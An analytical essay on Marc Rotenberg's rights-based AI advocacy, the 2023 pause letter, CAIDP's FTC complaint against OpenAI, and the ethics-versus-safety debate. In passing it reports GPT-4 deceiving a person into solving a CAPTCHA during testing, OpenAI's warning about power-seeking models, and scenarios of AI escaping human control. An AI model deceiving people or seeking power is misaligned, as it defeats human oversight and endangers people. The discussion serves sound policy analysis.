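# Marc Rotenberg, the 2023 AI pause letter, and the argument between AI rights and AI safety

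## Rotenberg's rights-based view of AI before March 2023

Marc Rotenberg is an American privacy lawyer and the founder of the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a Washington non-profit that advises governments on AI law and trains people to work on it. In March 2023 he signed "Pause Giant AI Experiments", an open letter in which the Future of Life Institute asked laboratories for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. On 30 March CAIDP cited the letter in a complaint to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that enforces consumer protection law, and asked the agency to halt commercial releases of GPT. Many of the letter's supporters were worried about machines that humans could no longer control, but Rotenberg came from the rights-based approach, which governs AI through legal rights and duties such as fairness, transparency, privacy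 and the power to contest a decision.

### From privacy complaints to AI policy

Before CAIDP, Rotenberg ran the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group that he co-founded, according to Georgetown Law, where he has taught. In 2014, as he and two colleagues recalled in *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2018), EPIC began a campaign for "algorithmic transparency", the principle that people should be able to find out how a computer reached a decision about them. Rotenberg described this as a right, telling a UNESCO audience in 2015, "Knowledge of the algorithm is a fundamental right, a human right" (reprinted in CAIDP's *Commentaries*). In a 2019 letter to the *New York Times*, he asked democratic countries to agree on red lines, meaning legal bans on certain types of AI system or use.

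EPIC's usual method was to file a complaint asking the FTC to investigate a company. The FTC can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. In April 2018 EPIC and other consumer organisations complained that Facebook was scanning photographs for facial matches without people's consent. The following year the FTC found Facebook's use of facial recognition deceptive.

EPIC applied this method to AI in November 2019, when it filed a complaint against HireVue. More than 700 employers used HireVue's software, which scored job candidates from video interviews. According to the company, as EPIC reported in *In re HireVue*, facial expressions accounted for 10 to 30 percent of a candidate's score. Candidates could not see the score or the logic behind it. In its *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019), EPIC argued that the scoring was unfair and that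 HireVue deceived people by denying that it used facial recognition. Under US law, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs, and the FTC may also consider "established public policies." EPIC said that a set of international AI principles endorsed by the United States counted as such a policy. The principles had no legal force of their own, so EPIC was trying to give them some through a statute that bound HireVue.

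HireVue dropped facial analysis in January 2021. EPIC (2021) noted that this came a year after its complaint and that the company had acknowledged a public outcry, so publicity probably contributed to the decision. EPIC had also gone beyond single cases in February 2020, when it petitioned the FTC to write general rules for commercial AI.

Rotenberg started CAIDP that July at the Michael Dukakis Institute in Boston. The Michael Dukakis Institute (2020) introduced him as someone who had recently campaigned for a human rights framework for AI and for a moratorium on face surveillance. He had therefore called for a halt before the 2023 letter, but to one use of AI rather than to the training of models. CAIDP's main product was a comparison of governments. Its first report, *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values*, appeared in December 2020 and covered 30 countries and government organisations,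 according to CAIDP's review of 2020.

### The Universal Guidelines and the OECD Principles

Two short documents recur throughout this work. One is the *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence*, which The Public Voice, a civil society coalition that EPIC founded, released in Brussels on 23 October 2018, during the international conference of data protection commissioners. Rotenberg helped draft the guidelines, according to his profile on the OECD's website. They set out two rights for individuals, eight obligations for institutions and two prohibitions.

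The right to transparency entitles people to know the basis of any AI decision that concerns them, including the factors and logic behind it. In an explanatory memorandum, the drafters conceded that a person may be unable to interpret a particular decision, but they still required institutions to make an explanation possible. The fairness obligation forbids "unfair bias" and "impermissible discriminatory decisions". The drafters accepted that every automated system reflects some bias, and they offered no simple test for when bias becomes unfair.

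Under the assessment obligation, an institution may deploy an AI system only after an "adequate evaluation" of its purpose, benefits and risks. The memorandum adds that the evaluation should settle whether the system should exist at all, and that the project "should not move forward" if the evaluation reveals substantial risks, for instance to public safety or cybersecurity. Neither text defines "adequate" or requires an outside evaluator. A separate public safety obligation covers only systems that direct or control physical devices, so on a literal reading it does not apply to a chatbot.

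The second document came from governments. In May 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, adopted its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*. The five principles in it became the OECD AI Principles. An expert group of more than 50 people had done the preparatory work over four meetings. Rotenberg was in that group and helped with the drafting, according to the American Law Institute, a lawyers' body that elected him a member. OECD recommendations are not legally binding, but governments that adhere to one make a political commitment to do their best to follow it.

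Much of the content of the OECD AI Principles overlaps with the Universal Guidelines. Companies and agencies should respect human rights and fairness, answer for how their systems work, and give people harmed by an AI decision enough information to challenge it. The OECD's safety provision says that AI systems should work properly in normal use, under "foreseeable use or misuse" and in other adverse conditions, and should not pose an "unreasonable safety risk". Because the provision covers foreseeable misuse, a developer cannot simply blame the user. The word "unreasonable" implies that some risk is tolerable, but the OECD did not say how much. It also did not limit the rule to small or familiar harms, so someone could apply it to very large ones.

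The OECD asked for risk management at every stage of a system's life rather than a single test before release. Its 2019 text imposed no duty to shut anything down. The OECD didn't add until 2024 that people should have the means to override, repair or safely decommission a system that behaves in undesired ways. When Rotenberg signed the letter, only the Universal Guidelines contained an explicit rule about losing control.

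### What the termination obligation meant

That rule, the twelfth and last provision, requires an institution to shut down an AI system it has set up once human control of the system "is no longer possible". The drafters called this "the ultimate statement of accountability" and gave it three sentences in the memorandum. They based it on the presumption that AI systems must remain under human control.

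Rotenberg seems to have meant the termination obligation to cover discriminatory systems as well as dangerous ones, although today it sounds like a warning about runaway machines. The better evidence is a set of comments that he signed for EPIC three days after the Brussels launch, addressed to the National Science Foundation, which funds much US research. The comments mention the obligation first in a discussion of autonomous vehicles, weapons and other systems that raise questions of public safety, and again in a discussion of hiring and pay, where EPIC applied it to systems that an assessment had found "unfair, invalid, or discriminatory". The memorandum's reading list includes the Asilomar AI Principles, which came out of a 2017 conference organised by the Future of Life Institute, but this is thin evidence of influence, since the list also contains privacy statutes and books on biased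 algorithms.

The second use stretches the wording considerably. An employer can switch off a biased screening program at any time, so human control remains possible in the ordinary sense. EPIC's reading makes sense only if control also requires that the people in charge can make the system act lawfully and that they answer for what it does. On that view, a discriminatory hiring tool and an autonomous weapon fail in a similar way. This broad reading also shows how far Rotenberg stood from the scenario that worries many AI safety researchers, in which a capable system pursues its own goals and resists correction. Neither the Guidelines nor the comments describe such a system or mention human extinction.

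The obligation has large gaps as a rule for that scenario. It falls on the institution that runs the system, which may have strong commercial reasons to believe that it is still in control, and no regulator or auditor has the power to overrule it. There is also no test for when control has been lost. EPIC knew this and asked for research into "assessment tools to determine loss of autonomy", by which it presumably meant the loss of human control. The hardest gap is that switching a system off requires some control over it, so an institution that had truly lost control might be unable to comply. The obligation works best in the middle cases, where people can no longer predict or correct a system but can still switch it off.

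The timing of the termination obligation is also a weakness. EPIC's September 2018 draft required an institution to terminate a system "if it will lose control", which would have obliged it to act on a forecast. The final version applies only once control is no longer possible. However, the principles were written for legislators to turn into national law, and such principles usually leave the details of implementation for later. The assessment obligation also provides an earlier safeguard, since it requires an institution not to proceed with a dangerous project. That duty seems more useful than the termination obligation for a system that might one day be impossible to stop.

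Rotenberg made little use of the termination obligation in the next few years. The HireVue complaint relied on four of the Universal Guidelines (transparency, fairness, assessment and accuracy) but left out termination, even though EPIC had said a year earlier that the duty covered unfair hiring systems. CAIDP did quote the termination obligation in its 2023 complaint, *In the Matter of OpenAI*.

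Rotenberg returned to the subject of control in a 2021 exchange with the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman. In *Human-Centered AI* (2021), Shneiderman recalled his 1997 public debates with Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab, who wanted software agents that take the initiative on a user's behalf. Shneiderman had wanted software that users understand and direct, and he still thought it dangerous to begin design from machine autonomy. Rotenberg agreed with him in a reply, *Maintaining Control Over AI* (2021), published in *Issues in Science and Technology*.

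The reply is mostly about institutions. Rotenberg endorsed keeping "a human in the loop", particularly in criminal justice and weapons, and treated algorithmic transparency as a way to hold humans accountable for automated decisions. He wanted organisations to complete a formal impact assessment before deploying a system, especially in hiring, education and public services, and to publish reports that outsiders could check. His model was the reporting requirement for wiretaps. When Congress first allowed electronic surveillance in criminal investigations, it also made law enforcement agencies publish detailed annual reports, which he wrote were still useful fifty years later.

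A wiretap is a powerful tool, and the danger lies in how officials use it. Reporting keeps them answerable, but it would do little about a tool that acted against its operators. Rotenberg mentioned "risks to public safety" in closing, but not terminating systems or catastrophe. By 2021, then, his framework included loss of control mainly as a failure of human accountability. A stronger idea of lost control appeared in one sentence of the Guidelines, but he had hardly developed it.

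### AI ethics and AI safety

The dispute after the letter was largely between two research communities. Under the working definition in *Whose Safety?* (2026), AI ethics studies the harms that AI systems cause to people and groups, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and decisions that nobody is accountable for. Its researchers tend to trace these harms to the society and the companies around a system. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes the field as looking for remedies in regulation and in giving affected people a say in design, as well as in better code.

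AI safety is the study of how to keep highly capable systems from doing serious damage, whether because people misuse them, they pursue aims their makers did not intend, or humans lose control of them. Roytburg and Miller trace the field to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both argued that a machine far more intelligent than humans could destroy humanity. Much of the daily work is more technical, such as finding out what happens inside a model or how people can supervise a system that outperforms them. Definitions of AI safety often centre on catastrophic risk, the risk of very large-scale harm, but *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) rejects a sharp boundary between catastrophic and lesser harms.

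Existential risk is the part of catastrophic risk that threatens human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's future. People often mention it together with longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time, but the two are separate. Longtermists have a special reason to care about extinction, because it would prevent all later generations from existing, though people who care only about those now alive also have an obvious reason to want to avoid it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, warn against the common assumption that AI safety researchers are all committed longtermists.

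Roytburg and Miller examined papers from twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one of the two communities. But among authors with at least two relevant papers, 51 percent had a record that mixed the two. The 51 percent figure is generous, because they sorted papers by keywords and counted a paper as mixed if it contained a single term from the other field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model score 3,536 papers from both fields and found little open hostility. About 95 percent of the papers did not seriously engage with the other field, and only 32 were written to confront it.

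Many people in AI belong to neither group. Only 6,442 of the 102,329 conference papers that Roytburg and Miller collected dealt with safety or ethics. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that many had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety, and that those who knew least about it worried least about catastrophe.

Rotenberg does not fit neatly into AI ethics or AI safety. His concerns before 2023 were mostly those of AI ethics, but he had reached them through data protection law, which is older than both fields. He was also interested in control, where the two fields overlap. Roytburg and Miller note that work on accountability in AI ethics and oversight in AI safety both address how people can reliably supervise a complex system.

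## The pause letter and the FTC complaint, March 2023

CAIDP called for a halt before the Future of Life Institute's letter became public. On 19 March 2023, a few days after OpenAI released GPT-4, CAIDP argued for a moratorium on generative AI in a presentation called "Hitting the Pause Button". The next day, CAIDP (2023) announced that it would file a complaint that week asking the FTC to stop new commercial versions of GPT until appropriate safeguards existed. The letter is dated 22 March but became news only on 28 and 29 March, by which time it had more than 1,100 signatories, according to Fortune (2023). CAIDP filed on 30 March, later than it had planned, which allowed it to cite the letter.

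Meyer (2023) pointed out in *OpenAI's ChatGPT faces U.S. FTC complaint* that CAIDP had announced its plan first. That order does not prove that the two groups worked separately. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), its staff consulted the heads of several AI non-profits while writing the letter. The Institute did not name them, so it is unclear whether Rotenberg saw an early version. Other people had already proposed a pause. In February, the AI researcher Gary Marcus and the Canadian politician Michelle Rempel Garner published an essay asking whether it was time to "hit the pause button on AI", and CAIDP cited it in the complaint.

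### Rotenberg's reasons for a pause

Rotenberg signed the 20 March statement with Merve Hickok, CAIDP's chair. They complained that generative AI systems made things up, described how to commit terrorist acts and could support mass surveillance. They also objected that OpenAI had disclosed little about GPT-4's training data and released the model without an independent impact assessment. Rotenberg had made similar points about other systems for years.

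The statement ended with stronger language than Rotenberg had used in his 2021 exchange with Ben Shneiderman. Rotenberg and Hickok wrote that unless people could keep control of these systems, they would be unable to manage "the catastrophic outcomes that may emerge", and that people needed to act "before we lose control". But the two still seem to have been thinking mainly about control by institutions. They wanted a pause so that laws and society could catch up, and they did not describe a machine that resists its operators.

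Rotenberg gave similar reasons for signing the letter. In *Wired*'s *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT*, he called the letter "timely and important", hoped it would receive "widespread support", and said people needed to consider the risks of "rapid deployment". Fox News quoted him in the headline *Elon Musk's call to pause AI developments 'exactly correct'*. He told Birnbaum and Ludlow, in *OpenAI targeted in FTC complaint urging halt of GPT rollouts*, that a "practical solution" would come from the FTC, which should prevent further releases of GPT until "adequate safeguards" were available.

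Rotenberg does not mention extinction in any of these remarks, and his signing the letter does not show that he feared it. Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, also signed, but told *Wired* that he was not personally concerned about existential dangers. The Future of Life Institute acknowledged that not all signatories agreed with everything in the letter.

### What the letter asked for

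The Future of Life Institute's short letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) calls mainly for all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The Institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors. If the labs did not agree quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

The Institute's main reason was competition between labs, which it said were in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that even their creators could not understand, predict or reliably control. It asked whether people should let machines spread propaganda, automate all jobs, or eventually outnumber and replace humans, and whether they should risk losing control of civilisation. It argued that "unelected tech leaders" should not make these decisions. It said labs should develop powerful systems only once they were confident that the effects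 would be positive and the risks manageable, and that they should need more confidence for systems with larger potential effects. OpenAI had written that independent review before training might become important "at some point", and the Institute replied that this point had come.

During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols for outside experts to audit. The Institute also asked for new AI regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on AI output, audits, liability for harm, public money for safety research, and institutions able to cope with economic and political disruption. A supporter of the rights-based approach could accept most of this list without believing that AI might end civilisation.

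The pause had two practical problems. The Institute had not defined "more powerful than GPT-4", though it later suggested a limit on the computation used in a training run. It also conceded that the governance work would take longer than six months, but hoped the pause would create the political will to do it.

### How CAIDP used the letter

Most of the 46-page complaint concerns harms that GPT-4 was causing or could soon cause, such as biased output, fraud and loss of privacy. Gizmodo's *AI Ethics Group Says ChatGPT Violates FTC Rules, Calls for Investigation* said that CAIDP mostly avoided predictions of an existential threat. That is fair, since only three of the 168 numbered paragraphs deal with existential risk or with losing control over the future. But in several paragraphs before those three, CAIDP used OpenAI's own warnings to connect consumer protection with much larger dangers.

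The warnings came from GPT-4's system card, a document in which OpenAI described the model's risks and the precautions it had taken. OpenAI wrote that new abilities often emerge in more powerful models, and that the concerning ones include acting on long-term plans and gaining power and resources, which it called "power-seeking". CAIDP stressed that OpenAI had acknowledged this risk and released GPT-4 anyway. A seller's knowledge of a danger matters in consumer protection, but the passage is about more powerful models in general, so it is weak evidence that GPT-4 itself would seek power.

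CAIDP had better evidence on racing between AI companies. In the same document, OpenAI said it worried that this competition would lower safety standards. It had asked expert forecasters how to reduce the pressure, and they predicted that delaying GPT-4 by another six months would help. CAIDP could therefore use OpenAI's own research to support a delay, and this argument closely matches the letter's main reason for a pause.

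CAIDP then conceded that existential risk "falls outside the realm of the FTC's legal authority", but said it was important to recognise how widely people discussed it. It quoted Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who had also signed the letter. Russell had warned that humans would inevitably lose control over their future if developers kept to the "standard model" of AI, in which they must define a system's objectives in advance. People may leave something important out of an objective, and a very capable machine would pursue that objective regardless. Russell proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want.

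CAIDP turned Russell's point about machines that are too certain of their goals into one about users who are too certain of a chatbot's answers. It summarised him as telling people to be aware of uncertainty in AI models at a time when companies were selling products "designed to persuade us that they provide near-perfect answers". Overconfident answers are a real consumer problem, and the FTC can act against misleading products. But solving that problem would do little about the one Russell described, so this is the weakest link between the complaint's two kinds of harm.

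The letter appears next, at the start of CAIDP's argument that the FTC needed to act. CAIDP quoted the letter's demand for a six-month pause and its request for new AI regulators, then listed prominent signatories, including Yoshua Bengio, Russell, Elon Musk and Rotenberg himself. Rotenberg also signed the complaint as CAIDP's general counsel, so CAIDP was partly citing its own president as an outside authority. This hardly matters, because the list also includes many independent experts.

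More seriously, CAIDP's quotation joined the demand for a pause to a later sentence about making current systems safer, without an ellipsis. The omitted text included the Institute's call for a government moratorium, which would have been useful to CAIDP because it was asking a government agency to intervene. It also included the statement that the pause concerned only the race to ever-larger models, not AI development in general.

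In its complaint, CAIDP asked the FTC to halt further commercial deployment of GPT and to require an independent assessment of GPT products before future deployment. Under its proposal, assessment would continue throughout the system's life, and OpenAI would have to comply with the FTC's existing AI guidance. CAIDP also asked for a public system for reporting incidents and new baseline standards for the generative AI market.

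### Comparing the two demands

CAIDP described the letter as a call to suspend "further deployment" of large language models such as GPT-4 and said this was "precisely the focus of this Complaint". But the letter and the complaint made quite different demands.

| | The letter | The complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Activity to stop | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Further commercial deployment of GPT |
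| Who would have to stop | All AI labs | OpenAI |
| Means | Voluntary pause, with a government moratorium as a fallback | Legal order from the FTC |
| Duration | At least six months | Until safeguards exist |

OpenAI could have complied with the letter while continuing to sell GPT-4 to new customers. The Future of Life Institute confirmed on 31 March that the pause did not cover systems already on the market. CAIDP could not have read this before filing, but the letter already referred to "training". OpenAI could also have obeyed the order CAIDP wanted and still trained a much stronger model for internal use. CAIDP's request for assessment throughout a system's life might have covered some of that work, but CAIDP did not ask for a halt to training.

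"Precisely" is therefore wrong, although the two demands overlap. Meeting either one would have delayed the sale of a more powerful GPT model, and a ban on sales would have weakened OpenAI's reason to train one. The difference matters most for the harms that each group emphasised. A pause in training GPT-4's successor would not help a user whom GPT-4 misleads. A ban on commercial releases would come too late if a model could become dangerous before anyone sells it.

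The two texts overlapped more in their sources. Both cite Russell's book *Human Compatible*, a DeepMind paper on the social risks of language models, and *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues on the harms of large language models. The Institute's reading list also includes Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and work on power-seeking AI, neither of which CAIDP cited. In a test that OpenAI described in the system card, GPT-4 tricked a person into solving a CAPTCHA, an online puzzle meant to keep out bots. CAIDP listed this under deception, while the Institute used it in its answers to critics as evidence that AI systems were becoming more powerful and open to misuse.

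Both groups also relied on the OECD's principle against "unreasonable" safety risks. CAIDP presented it as a policy the FTC should consider. The Future of Life Institute cited it as "legal precedent" for requiring that advanced AI be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". This overstated the principle, which is non-binding and tolerates some risk. "Beyond a reasonable doubt" is the standard of proof for a criminal conviction, and a developer could fail to meet it even if the remaining risk was small. The principle supports CAIDP's more modest request for assessment and safeguards better than it supports the letter's standard.

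### What counts as unfair under Section 5

CAIDP's complaint depended on Section 5 of the FTC Act, the same ban on unfair or deceptive practices that EPIC had used against HireVue. Under the statutory test, which *Misinterpreting Section 5(n) of the FTC Act* (2024) quotes, the FTC has no authority to declare a practice unfair unless it meets all three of these conditions:

- The practice causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers.
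- Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves.
- Benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh the injury.

The FTC (1980) explained these conditions in a policy statement. Substantial injury usually means financial loss or an unwarranted risk to health or safety. Emotional harm is not normally enough, and "merely speculative" harm does not count. But a practice can qualify if it does a little harm to many people or creates a "significant risk of concrete harm". When the FTC weighs benefits, it also considers the burdens its remedy would impose, including weaker incentives to innovate.

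The test gives documents like the Universal Guidelines only a limited role. In the 1970s the FTC used its power over unfairness against what it saw as violations of public policy. It later called this a misuse that had caused "consternation in Congress". In 1994 Congress wrote the present test into law. The FTC may still consider established public policies as evidence, but they cannot be the main basis for finding a practice unfair, as CAIDP acknowledged in a footnote.

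CAIDP argued that both the OECD Principles and the Universal Guidelines were established policies. Under the 1980 statement, a policy the FTC relies on heavily should appear in formal sources such as statutes or court decisions. The US government had at least endorsed the OECD Principles, but the Universal Guidelines came from civil society, so their termination obligation could add little to the case unless CAIDP also proved consumer injury.

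### Applying the test to a data leak and a loss of control

Two examples show how much the test can cover. Both are analyses of how the law might apply, not findings by the FTC or a court.

ChatGPT leaked some users' data on 20 March 2023, the date of CAIDP's statement. OpenAI explained that a change to its server had triggered a bug in open-source software that could send one user's data to another. Some people saw the titles of other users' chats, and may also have seen the first message of a new conversation. The bug may also have exposed payment information for 1.2 percent of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers active during a nine-hour period, including names, email addresses and the last four digits of credit card numbers, but not full card numbers. CAIDP's complaint said that OpenAI had displayed private chat histories to other users, which suggests a larger leak of conversations than OpenAI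 described.

Users could not have avoided the leak, because they could not inspect OpenAI's servers, and nobody benefited from it. It is less clear whether the injury was substantial. Embarrassment over a chat title would probably not be enough, but exposed payment details created a concrete risk of fraud. OpenAI believed that very few users' data had reached someone else. The FTC would also need to show that the leak resulted from an unfair practice, such as careless testing, since even a careful company can have a bug.

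The leak therefore fits the test fairly well, though the FTC might not win. But the leak would mainly justify an order to improve security, and it is hard to see why it would justify stopping the release of GPT models.

Suppose that OpenAI plans to release a future model that could escape human control and cause many deaths. The injury would be substantial, and consumers could not avoid it by choosing another chatbot. It would be harder to show that the release is "likely" to cause that injury.

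The FTC once interpreted the word "likely" broadly. In its 2016 decision against LabMD, a medical laboratory that had exposed patient data, it held that a serious enough potential injury can make a practice unfair even when that injury is improbable, according to the law blog Inside Privacy. The decision's main precedent, according to the law firm WilmerHale, was a case against the tractor maker International Harvester, in which the FTC had found a risk below 0.001 percent sufficient because the injuries could be fatal.

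On this view, the FTC can weigh probability and severity together. If a release had a one-in-100,000 chance of killing a million people, the expected toll would be ten deaths, which any regulator would take seriously. But the result depends on the probability, and nobody has a reliable figure for loss of control. The tractor estimate was based on accidents that had already happened. Without a similar record, someone could justify banning almost any new technology by imagining a large enough disaster. The FTC's rule against speculative harm is useful partly because it prevents this.

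When LabMD asked a federal appeals court to suspend the FTC's order, the court doubted the FTC's view that "likely" could cover an event with a low probability, according to the case summary on Midpage and an analysis on Mondaq. The ruling was preliminary, but its reasoning would be a serious obstacle to a case about catastrophic risk. If an event must be likely before the FTC can consider how bad it would be, a small chance of an enormous disaster never counts. The FTC would also have to weigh the risk against the benefits people already get from GPT, which are much easier to demonstrate.

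The test also makes it hard to use consumer law against training, because a model that a company trains but never sells may not injure any consumers, at least until it affects people outside the laboratory. This may be why CAIDP asked the FTC to stop commercial releases even though its president had signed a letter about training.

The FTC could still have helped address severe risks, because it can open an investigation and demand information without first proving that a company broke the law. Evidence that a model had helped criminals write malware, or had evaded its operators' controls in a test, would make a warning about future harm less speculative. CAIDP's requests for an investigation and independent assessments were more promising than its request for a halt, because they could produce the evidence needed to order one.

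## Why AI ethics researchers rejected the letter

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) criticised the rush to build ever-larger language models. The Future of Life Institute cited the paper only in a note to its letter, but CAIDP quoted it on bias and transparency, and told the FTC that the call for a moratorium "follows from the earlier work of Dr. Timnit Gebru". On 31 March, the day after CAIDP filed, Gebru and her three listed co-authors published a statement against the letter.

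### The paper and the statement

A language model learns from a huge collection of text to predict words. Bender and colleagues argued that such a model strings words together by probability without understanding them, like a parrot, and that people readily see meaning in the result. They also warned that unselected web text carries dominant views that harm marginalised groups. A developer that collects more text than it can document accumulates what they called "documentation debt", which makes it hard to trace a harm to its source. They wanted developers to weigh environmental and financial costs first, choose and document their data, consider the people a system would affect, and look for alternatives to ever-larger models. According to Fortune, the paper contributed to Google's decision to fire Gebru, then a leader of its AI ethics team.

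CAIDP's claim that the moratorium call came from Gebru's work is partly right, because the Future of Life Institute, like Gebru, wanted developers to step back from a race to ever-larger models. CAIDP quoted an interview in which Gebru said, "We have to figure out how to slow down". But in the same sentence she called for investment in people "who see an alternative future", so she wanted a different kind of research as well as a slower pace. She was speaking before the letter existed, although CAIDP's footnote misdates the interview to the day after the filing. CAIDP would have had a stronger case if it had claimed only that its own sections on bias and documentation drew on her work.

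Gebru's research institute, DAIR, published the response. According to the summary of DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, the harms of AI are "real and present" and come from what people and corporations do when they deploy automated systems. The authors wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks on AI output, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them (quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*). They were not surprised that a longtermist organisation had written the letter, but were dismayed that so many computing professionals had signed it.

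### Hype about what AI can do

Bender thought the letter fed the hype around AI even though it was presented as a warning about AI's dangers. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor developed this objection in *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, published on AI Snake Oil. They called the letter "criti-hype", meaning criticism that makes a product seem more powerful than it is. The Institute had said that AI was becoming "human-competitive at general tasks" and cited OpenAI's report on GPT-4. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that exams written for people are a poor measure of how useful a model is in practice. They feared that this exaggeration would help AI companies, partly by giving them an excuse to keep their models secret.

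The Future of Life Institute replied that it assumed AI as capable as people at almost any task was possible and would come sooner than many expected. It admitted it might be wrong, but said the implications for society would be profound if it was right. This is a good reply, because a serious risk can justify precautions before it is certain. AI has also advanced quickly since 2023, so the Institute's forecast has held up better than its critics' doubts. Still, the critics were right that exam results were weak evidence at the time.

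They also had good reason to object to how the Future of Life Institute used their research. The Institute cited the "Stochastic Parrots" paper to support a sentence about the risks of AI with "human-competitive intelligence", although Bender and colleagues had written about models that they believed did not understand language. The citation was a mistake by the standard of Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, who said that citing someone "just means we claim they're endorsing that sentence", according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

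Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist at the University of Connecticut, had a similar complaint. The Institute cited her work in support of the same sentence, but she had argued that AI already in use could worsen existential threats such as nuclear war and climate change. "AI does not need to reach human-level intelligence to exacerbate those risks," she told Reuters. Her position shows that a critic of the letter could take catastrophic risk seriously.

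The charge of hype applies only slightly to Rotenberg. CAIDP treated OpenAI's account of GPT-4 as possibly deceptive, and it quoted Narayanan and Kapoor's warning that OpenAI may have tested the model on its own training data. But it also quoted Jack Clark of Anthropic, a rival AI company, on "the true power of GPT-4", and relied on OpenAI's warning about power-seeking.

### The influence of longtermism

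Gebru and her co-authors associated the Institute with a future in which enhanced humans colonise space and create trillions of digital people. Someone who gives all those possible lives full weight may consider discrimination or low pay today minor by comparison. The researchers worried that this philosophy had determined which risks the letter emphasised.

But the longtermism objection is mainly about the Institute's motives, since its argument in the letter does not depend on longtermism. A loss of control would also harm people alive now. The Institute had also cited work by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, who defended the letter. He told Reuters that it was sensible to consider unlikely events with devastating consequences.

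Critics also pointed to the Institute's funding. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reports that the Institute received about €3.5 million from the Musk Foundation in 2021, making the foundation its largest listed donor. Tegmark said Musk had no role in drafting the letter. Funding and philosophy may help explain why an organisation chooses a cause, but they do not show that its argument is wrong.

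Neither the complaint nor Rotenberg's comments on the letter appeal to the interests of distant generations. CAIDP did cite Katja Grace, whom it described as a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. It used her work to argue that societies already slow down some technologies, such as medicines and nuclear energy, over safety or ethical concerns, a point that doesn't depend on longtermism.

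### Future machines or present companies

Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the paper, told Reuters, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." Narayanan and Kapoor matched several of the letter's fears with harms already happening. The Institute had asked about machines that spread propaganda, and the two writers pointed to people who trust incorrect AI answers. The news site CNET had drafted 77 financial articles with an automated tool and later found errors in 41 of them. On jobs, they worried less about total automation than about companies using artists' work without payment and workers filtering toxic material for ChatGPT for less than two dollars an hour. On loss of control, they wrote about chatbots that leaked confidential details and assistants that hackers might take over.

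The Institute did blame companies to some extent, since it objected to the race between labs and wanted liability for harm. In its answers to critics, it also called discrimination, the concentration of economic power and effects on workers serious problems, and said it had supported the FTC's action on misleading AI claims. But the letter does not identify anyone an AI company had already hurt. Narayanan and Kapoor noted that the pause would not have helped those people either.

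This objection hardly applies to Rotenberg. In his complaint, he names OpenAI, documents harms to users and asks for an order that the FTC could enforce. The complaint also covers in detail two of the three priorities in DAIR's statement, transparency and accountability, but leaves out the third, exploitative labour. CAIDP did not discuss the workers who filtered ChatGPT's content or the artists whose work trained image generators. Such claims fit awkwardly in a consumer complaint, but the omission matters to critics who see labour as central to how AI companies operate.

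Narayanan and Kapoor recommended "product safety and consumer protection" as a better framework than a pause, and CAIDP had chosen consumer protection for its FTC complaint. But parts of their critique also apply to the complaint. They opposed broad moratoriums and wanted different rules for different uses, such as search engines and medical tools, while CAIDP asked the FTC to halt new commercial releases of GPT for every use. They also doubted that anyone could contain language models, because the models were becoming cheap and easy to copy. A compressed version of Meta's LLaMA could already run on a 2020 laptop.

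An order against OpenAI would have had no effect on that copy of LLaMA. CAIDP's request for standards across the generative AI market partly addresses this problem, though standards are hard to enforce against software that anyone can copy. This enforcement problem is a stronger criticism of Rotenberg's proposal than anything in the dispute over longtermism.

### What Rotenberg's signature added

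Many critics also thought the letter diverted attention from present harms. Sarah Myers West is managing director of the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies how AI affects society. She said in the institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause* that the letter "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now". The Future of Life Institute replied that work on present harms and work on future risks were "not mutually exclusive".

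CAIDP's complaint supports the Institute on this point, since Rotenberg used the letter's publicity to ask for enforcement. CAIDP also quoted Myers West's warning in the complaint that hype could distract from the industry's dependence on a few companies.

The remaining objection is to the signature itself. Rotenberg could have filed the same complaint without signing the letter. The Institute listed him by name and title among its most prominent signatories, which suggested that the head of a rights organisation accepted its view of the main danger. His own comments were about rapid deployment and safeguards, but most people who saw the list would not have known that. The Institute then cited CAIDP's request to the FTC as part of the momentum for action, so each side gained some credibility from the other.

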